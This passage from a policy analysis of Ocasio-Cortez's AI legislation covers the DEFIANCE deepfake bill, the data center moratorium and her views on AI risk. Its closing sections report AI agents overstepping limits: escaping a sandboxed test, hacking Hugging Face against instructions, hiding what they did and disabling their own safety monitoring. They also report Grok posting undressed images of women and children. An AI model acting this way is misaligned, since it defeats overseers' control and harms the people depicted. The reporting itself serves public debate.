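On May 21, 2025, two days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Ocasio-Cortez reintroduced the bill as H.R. 3562. Her main partner this time was Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican who had also served on the Task Force. U.S. Congress' *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2025) names six Democratic and six Republican sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez and Lee, and five of the twelve had been Task Force members. The Task Force may have helped build these relationships,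 although Lieu was already a cosponsor in 2024.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the resulting images publicly in its replies. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, and Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ Roll Call, linked the timing to the outcry over AI-generated images.

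The bill only partly addresses that scandal. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, while the bill covers only nudity and explicit sexual conduct. It is also unclear whether victims could successfully sue AI companies under the bill, as the headline of Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026) suggests. To win against xAI, a victim would have to persuade a court that the company had "knowingly produced" a particular image, even though its software answers requests automatically. A suit against the user who typed the request would be much easier to win.

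### Objections to the bill

In 2024, Lummis objected that the bill was too broad and that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, disagrees, arguing that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images, not the sites that carry them, and so gives platforms no reason to suppress lawful speech. The bill's text mostly supports the foundation, because a platform that does not know about an image has not knowingly shared it. It is less clear whether a site that ignored a victim's complaint would be liable, though it might still be protected by Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

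Free speech is a harder problem for the DEFIANCE Act. American courts strongly protect parody, even when it is sexual and cruel, partly because nobody takes it as fact. Under the bill, a politician could sue over a realistic sexual image of themselves even if its maker had clearly marked it as satire. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, but they relied heavily on privacy, and a fake reveals no private fact about anyone's body. Supporters can reply that the bill would keep the 2022 law's exception for matters of public concern. They can also point to the support of two groups that often resist internet regulation.

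The Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version and expected it to have little effect on valuable speech. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* praises the current version as specific enough to avoid censorship.

A right to sue is also of little use against someone the victim cannot find. According to the bill's own findings, victims may not be able to tell who made an image. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account records, and the ten-year limit gives her time. But this costs money, and it fails if the offender has hidden his identity well. If he lives abroad, an American court may have no authority over him, and a foreign court may decline to enforce the judgment. The TAKE IT DOWN Act works better in these cases because a removal request goes to the platform and doesn't require knowing who posted the image.

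Many offenders, though, are classmates, former partners or colleagues rather than anonymous or foreign strangers, and the bill could work well against them, at least as a deterrent. Collecting the money could be harder, since few students have $150,000. The bill also makes no exception for defendants who are minors, so a 15-year-old could face the same fixed sum as an adult running a commercial website.

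OpenAI was the first AI company to endorse the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The endorsement helps the sponsors but required little sacrifice from the company, since the bill mainly targets people who use AI tools.

### The delay in the House

On January 22, 2026, Ocasio-Cortez and Lee held a press conference at the Capitol with Paris Hilton, a media personality whose ex-boyfriend had leaked an intimate video of her years earlier. Ocasio-Cortez described her conversations with Speaker Johnson as encouraging, and Garcia reported in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law* that Johnson already supported the bill. Six months later, the House had still not voted. Fox News reported that Ocasio-Cortez told a reporter to "ask Jim Jordan," the Ohio Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee.

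Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a July Politico report in which four people working on the bill said Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028. Jordan called it a "very important piece of legislation" and said he was talking to Lee, but gave no timetable. Lee said she had "growing concern" about the delay and that such considerations should not prevent a vote. A week later, Ocasio-Cortez herself said the bill was stuck because her name was on it, according to DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026).

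She may well be right. The bill had nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties, it had passed the Senate twice without objection, and Jordan didn't criticize its contents. But the four sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to embarrass the people blocking it. The 2024 version also died in Jordan's committee, which may have been because of hostility to its sponsor or because the bill was a low priority.

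Jordan is not the only obstacle. The House is holding the Senate's version "at the desk," so it has not gone to a committee, and Johnson could bring it to the floor without any action by Jordan. If the House passed it unchanged, it would go straight to the president. The sponsor of that version is Durbin, not Ocasio-Cortez, although she would surely get much of the credit.

Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask again for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). As of December 2, Semblen still listed the bill as held at the desk. It had found no member of Congress on record against the current version, but it had found a clear statement from only eight of 533, so this is weak evidence of how a vote would go. If the House does not pass the Senate bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both versions will lapse and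 the sponsors will have to start again in both chambers. Neither of the senators who led the bill would be there, since Graham died in July and Durbin is retiring.

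## Data centers and the dispute over which AI risks matter

Besides the deepfake bill, Ocasio-Cortez's main technology campaign concerns the data centers that run AI. Within about a year, she went from asking for a study to proposing a national ban on building them.

### Electric bills and well water

In 2025 she asked for an Energy Department study of how data centers affect household electric bills. The proposal does not appear to have become law.

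A study would have been useful because data centers can raise other customers' electricity rates or hold them down. When a utility builds power lines and generating capacity for a data center, it often recovers part of the cost from all its customers, so households can end up paying for equipment they don't need. But on a grid with spare capacity, a big new customer helps pay for existing equipment, which can keep rates lower for everyone else. Much depends on the terms that state regulators set.

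In 2026 Ocasio-Cortez visited communities near Meta's data center east of Atlanta, Georgia, where some residents blame the company for spoiling their water. One of them, Beverly Morris, told the BBC in 2025 that she believed the construction had disrupted her private well and filled it with sediment. She was afraid to drink the water. Meta denied responsibility and said that an independent study it commissioned found no harm to local groundwater from the data center's operation.

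On May 20, 2026, Ocasio-Cortez raised the matter with Jessica Kramer, the Environmental Protection Agency's senior official for water. She confronted Kramer with water that she said came from Morgan County, where Meta had built a data center, and the exchange went viral, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reported that she also wanted Congress to investigate how data centers affect water quality.

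Residents can say when their water changed, but the timing doesn't establish the cause. Sediment can get into a well because of nearby digging, a falling water table or the well's age. Identifying the cause would take tests from before construction and comparisons with wells farther away, and a water sample at a hearing provides neither. Meta's study doesn't settle the matter either, because the company paid for it and the finding it quoted concerns the data center's operation, while Morris blamed its construction. Federal drinking water law does not cover private household wells, so the EPA is unlikely to have the missing measurements. Their absence is a decent argument for the investigation Ocasio-Cortez wanted, but it doesn't show what that investigation would find.

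She took up data centers again at a markup on July 21. By then she had introduced a bill that would stop all new ones.

### What the moratorium bill would do

In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers that would last until Congress met a stated condition. He and Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill on March 25, 2026 (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). She introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors.

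The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts if it has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. These features are typical of AI facilities, but other computers have them too. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather research would fall under the ban even if it never ran an AI model, because the bill makes no exception for science, government or defense.

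The bill would ban building or upgrading covered data centers from the day it became law, even where construction had already begun. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the ban on upgrades as a ban on "expansion," but the bill's word is "upgrading," which could be much stricter. Replacing old chips with faster ones in the same building would not expand a data center, but a court might well decide that it was an upgrade.

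The bill would let existing data centers keep operating, and AI companies could keep training new models in them. It would therefore slow AI development without pausing it, although Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI."

The moratorium would last until Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring all of the following:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
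- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing jobs and that spread the companies' wealth.
- New or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- Data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs with strong labor standards.

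Meeting these conditions would still not be enough, since one of the new laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The bill would also bar American companies from exporting chips, computers, networking equipment or storage systems for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that require government approval of every AI product in advance and make companies share their AI wealth with the public. The restriction would therefore probably ban these exports to almost every country, including Britain and Japan as well as China.

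The Energy Department would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its finances, energy and water use, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, jobs and wages, and any agreements with utilities or governments. The department could use subpoenas and inspections to check the figures. This is the most practical part of the bill, and Congress could pass it without the moratorium. But the reports would not have to cover a data center's effect on its neighbors' electric bills, which she had wanted the department to study in 2025, or tests of nearby wells, the subject of the dispute in Georgia. Each report would also have to certify that the data center has used no public subsidies, which would not be true of many existing ones.

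The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce, where she is a member, and to Foreign Affairs. Republicans chair both committees, so she cannot force a hearing or a vote in either.

### Objections to a moratorium

A freeze would make computing capacity scarcer and more expensive for hospitals, researchers and ordinary businesses, which use the same data centers as the AI companies Ocasio-Cortez criticizes. It would also protect the companies that already own data centers from new competitors. *Why the Bernie-AOC AI Strategy Is a Gift to Big Tech* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, objected to the plan partly for that reason. The objection is strong because scarce capacity would be most valuable to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already own a great deal of it. The ban on upgrades would hurt them too, but a newcomer with no data center would be worse off.

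Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the moratorium "China First" and said the United States could regulate AI without letting China win, Fox News (2026) reported. Sanders's office answered such objections by citing the export rule, which it said would stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet." The rule would make it harder for American companies to escape the moratorium by building abroad, because they could not ship American hardware to most other countries. It would affect China less, because China makes its own AI chips and would have more reason to improve them. It could also push American allies toward Chinese suppliers.

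The bill's findings quote AI executives who have said they would support slowing down, but two of those quotations undercut the sponsors' case. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored trying to slow down if other countries also slowed. The moratorium would take effect regardless of what other countries did.

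The condition for ending the moratorium may be the bill's biggest weakness. At the March press conference, Ocasio-Cortez said development could continue once companies provided their own energy, invested in infrastructure and stopped free riding on the public. A company could meet those terms by itself, but it could not end the moratorium, which would last until Congress rewrote much of the country's technology, labor and environmental law. Some of the bill's conditions are also nearly impossible to guarantee. It is hard to see, for example, how a law could ensure that no large new building ever harmed the environment.

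Supporters can reply that these conditions are not binding, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them, but a repeal would need both chambers and normally the president's signature. If Congress did nothing, construction, which now continues by default, would stay frozen. The sponsors want this change because it would give the industry a reason to press for regulation instead of against it. The idea is clever, but it depends on a Congress that has yet to hold a House vote on Ocasio-Cortez's much narrower deepfake bill.

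Rahm Emanuel, the former Chicago mayor, made a similar point about Sanders's wider call to stop developing AI: "A pause is fine — but then what?" Otterbein and Thompson (2026) quoted him in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, a survey of nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Of these, only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, a California congressman, had expressed any support for a data center pause.

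The public is more sympathetic than the politicians. The same article cited a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their own community, and named two Republican candidates for statewide office who supported some kind of pause. Sanders's office said in March that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums and that 12 states were considering them. But these figures are weak evidence of support for a national ban, because someone who doesn't want a data center nearby may be happy to have it in another state.

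### The call to refuse AI money

On March 26, the day after announcing the bill with Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez called on politicians, "especially Dems," to pledge not to take "AI money." In a post printed by Latin Times (2026), she said that the industry was buying influence before the midterm elections and that Democrats who took its money would lose authority and trust. She herself had refused corporate PAC money since her first campaign.

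She did not define AI money, and the definition matters because a candidate can return a check from a company's PAC but cannot refuse help from a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, and the AI industry has put much of its political money into them. The companies also disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. A pledge would stop direct donations from both sides but not the larger sums spent by outside groups. Khanna has cosponsored a House bill to take super PAC money out of politics, which would address that spending but has to pass Congress.

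### Her view of catastrophic risk

Ocasio-Cortez seems to have said much less than Sanders about whether AI could escape human control. In her June release, she called for a framework to address "the existential harm AI poses to our society." She probably meant serious damage to society, because the harms she had just listed were surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills. People who study AI risk usually use "existential" to mean human extinction or something comparably final. The same statement had appeared in the March announcement, so she was not reacting to the AI security incidents of summer 2026.

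The March joint announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. Her office's June release used almost the same sentence but replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability." She may have wanted to avoid talk of extinction, or a staff member may have preferred the other wording.

When Otterbein and Thompson asked in August whether she supported Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control, her chief of staff pointed to the moratorium bill and declined to comment on the call itself. In September she went further, according to *Langer ut mot KI-gambling* (Grasaas-Stavenes, 2026), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen. It described her as warning against the "tech oligarchs'" doomsday story and as regarding fear of evil robots as a distraction from the industry's speculation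 and corruption. This is the newspaper's summary in Norwegian, not a quotation from her, so it is poor evidence of her exact position.

The June and September statements are compatible. Someone can believe both that AI is doing grave harm to society through surveillance, fraud and financial speculation, and that talk of hostile machines distracts from that harm. The September position is much harder to reconcile with her own bill, which treats the fear of such machines as a reason to legislate. Its findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out," and an appeal by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. She may have accepted Sanders's text so that both chambers would have matching bills, or she may think the danger is real but that executives exploit it. Her known statements fit either explanation.

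### Whether she judges AI better than Sanders

In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, published in The Nation, Marx (2026) argued that Ocasio-Cortez understands AI better than Sanders does. Marx, a technology critic who supports the moratorium, objected to a nine-minute video in which Sanders interviewed Anthropic's chatbot Claude about privacy and democracy. Claude gave answers that suited the direction of his questions. In Marx's view, Sanders has accepted the industry's exaggerations about mass unemployment and uncontrollable machines, which make the products look more powerful while hiding the damage they already do. Marx's examples of that damage were dependence on chatbots, encouragement of self-harm, polluted information and deepfakes. Marx credited Ocasio-Cortez with listening to victims and independent experts.

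Much of this is fair. A chatbot's agreement with its questioner is not evidence about AI policy, and Ocasio-Cortez's work on deepfakes does begin with people who have suffered identifiable harm. But Marx drew the contrast too sharply. Three weeks earlier, Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill that quotes Amodei, Elon Musk and Bill Gates on AI replacing human labor, and that makes preventing job losses a condition for ending the moratorium. The criticism that Sanders fell for the industry's story would therefore apply to her too.

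Marx's argument also depends on a low estimate of what AI can do. Marx endorsed describing chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids" and said they merely match a prompt to material in a vast store of data. That was already doubtful in July 2026, and the events of that summer made it untenable. In a letter to Speaker Johnson, the Office of Greg Casar (2026) described an OpenAI model that was supposed to be tested without internet access but reportedly escaped by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. A system cannot find an unknown flaw just by looking up the closest match in its data.

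Phillips (2026) made the opposing case in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Many on the left dismiss warnings about powerful AI as "criti-hype," criticism that helps companies by exaggerating their products. Phillips replied with the same OpenAI incident, in which a large group of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this despite explicit instructions to stay off the web, and they tried to hide what they had done. The Nation itself published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) two months after Marx's article.

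By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That month it also described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

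These incidents show that a leading company could not always keep its systems within the limits it had set, even if the agents were not hostile. They do not show that AI will destroy humanity. They are also hard to explain as marketing. Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, and he complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Greg Casar, 2026) that neither gave him everything he wanted. A company that wanted to impress people with its dangerous product would have little reason to withhold details. Sanders therefore has the stronger position on loss of control, though he has sometimes argued it badly. Ocasio-Cortez may still be right that speculation and corruption deserve more attention than they get.

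The difference affects policy. On September 23, Sanders and Casar unveiled a separate bill on AI development itself (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

| | Data center moratorium | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lead House sponsor | Ocasio-Cortez | Casar |
| What it would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily |
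| What would end the temporary ban | New laws, including one that expressly ends it | Safety rules from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Federal checks on AI | Approval before release, once Congress passes a law requiring it | Plans submitted before development, approval before public use |
| Other countries | Export ban on AI hardware | International agreements to ban superintelligence |

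The moratorium would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was using computers it already had. The approval system that Ocasio-Cortez's bill calls for might not have covered the attack either, since it would apply to products before release and the agents were still in testing. The Sanders–Casar bill would at least require a company to submit its plans before developing such an AI system.
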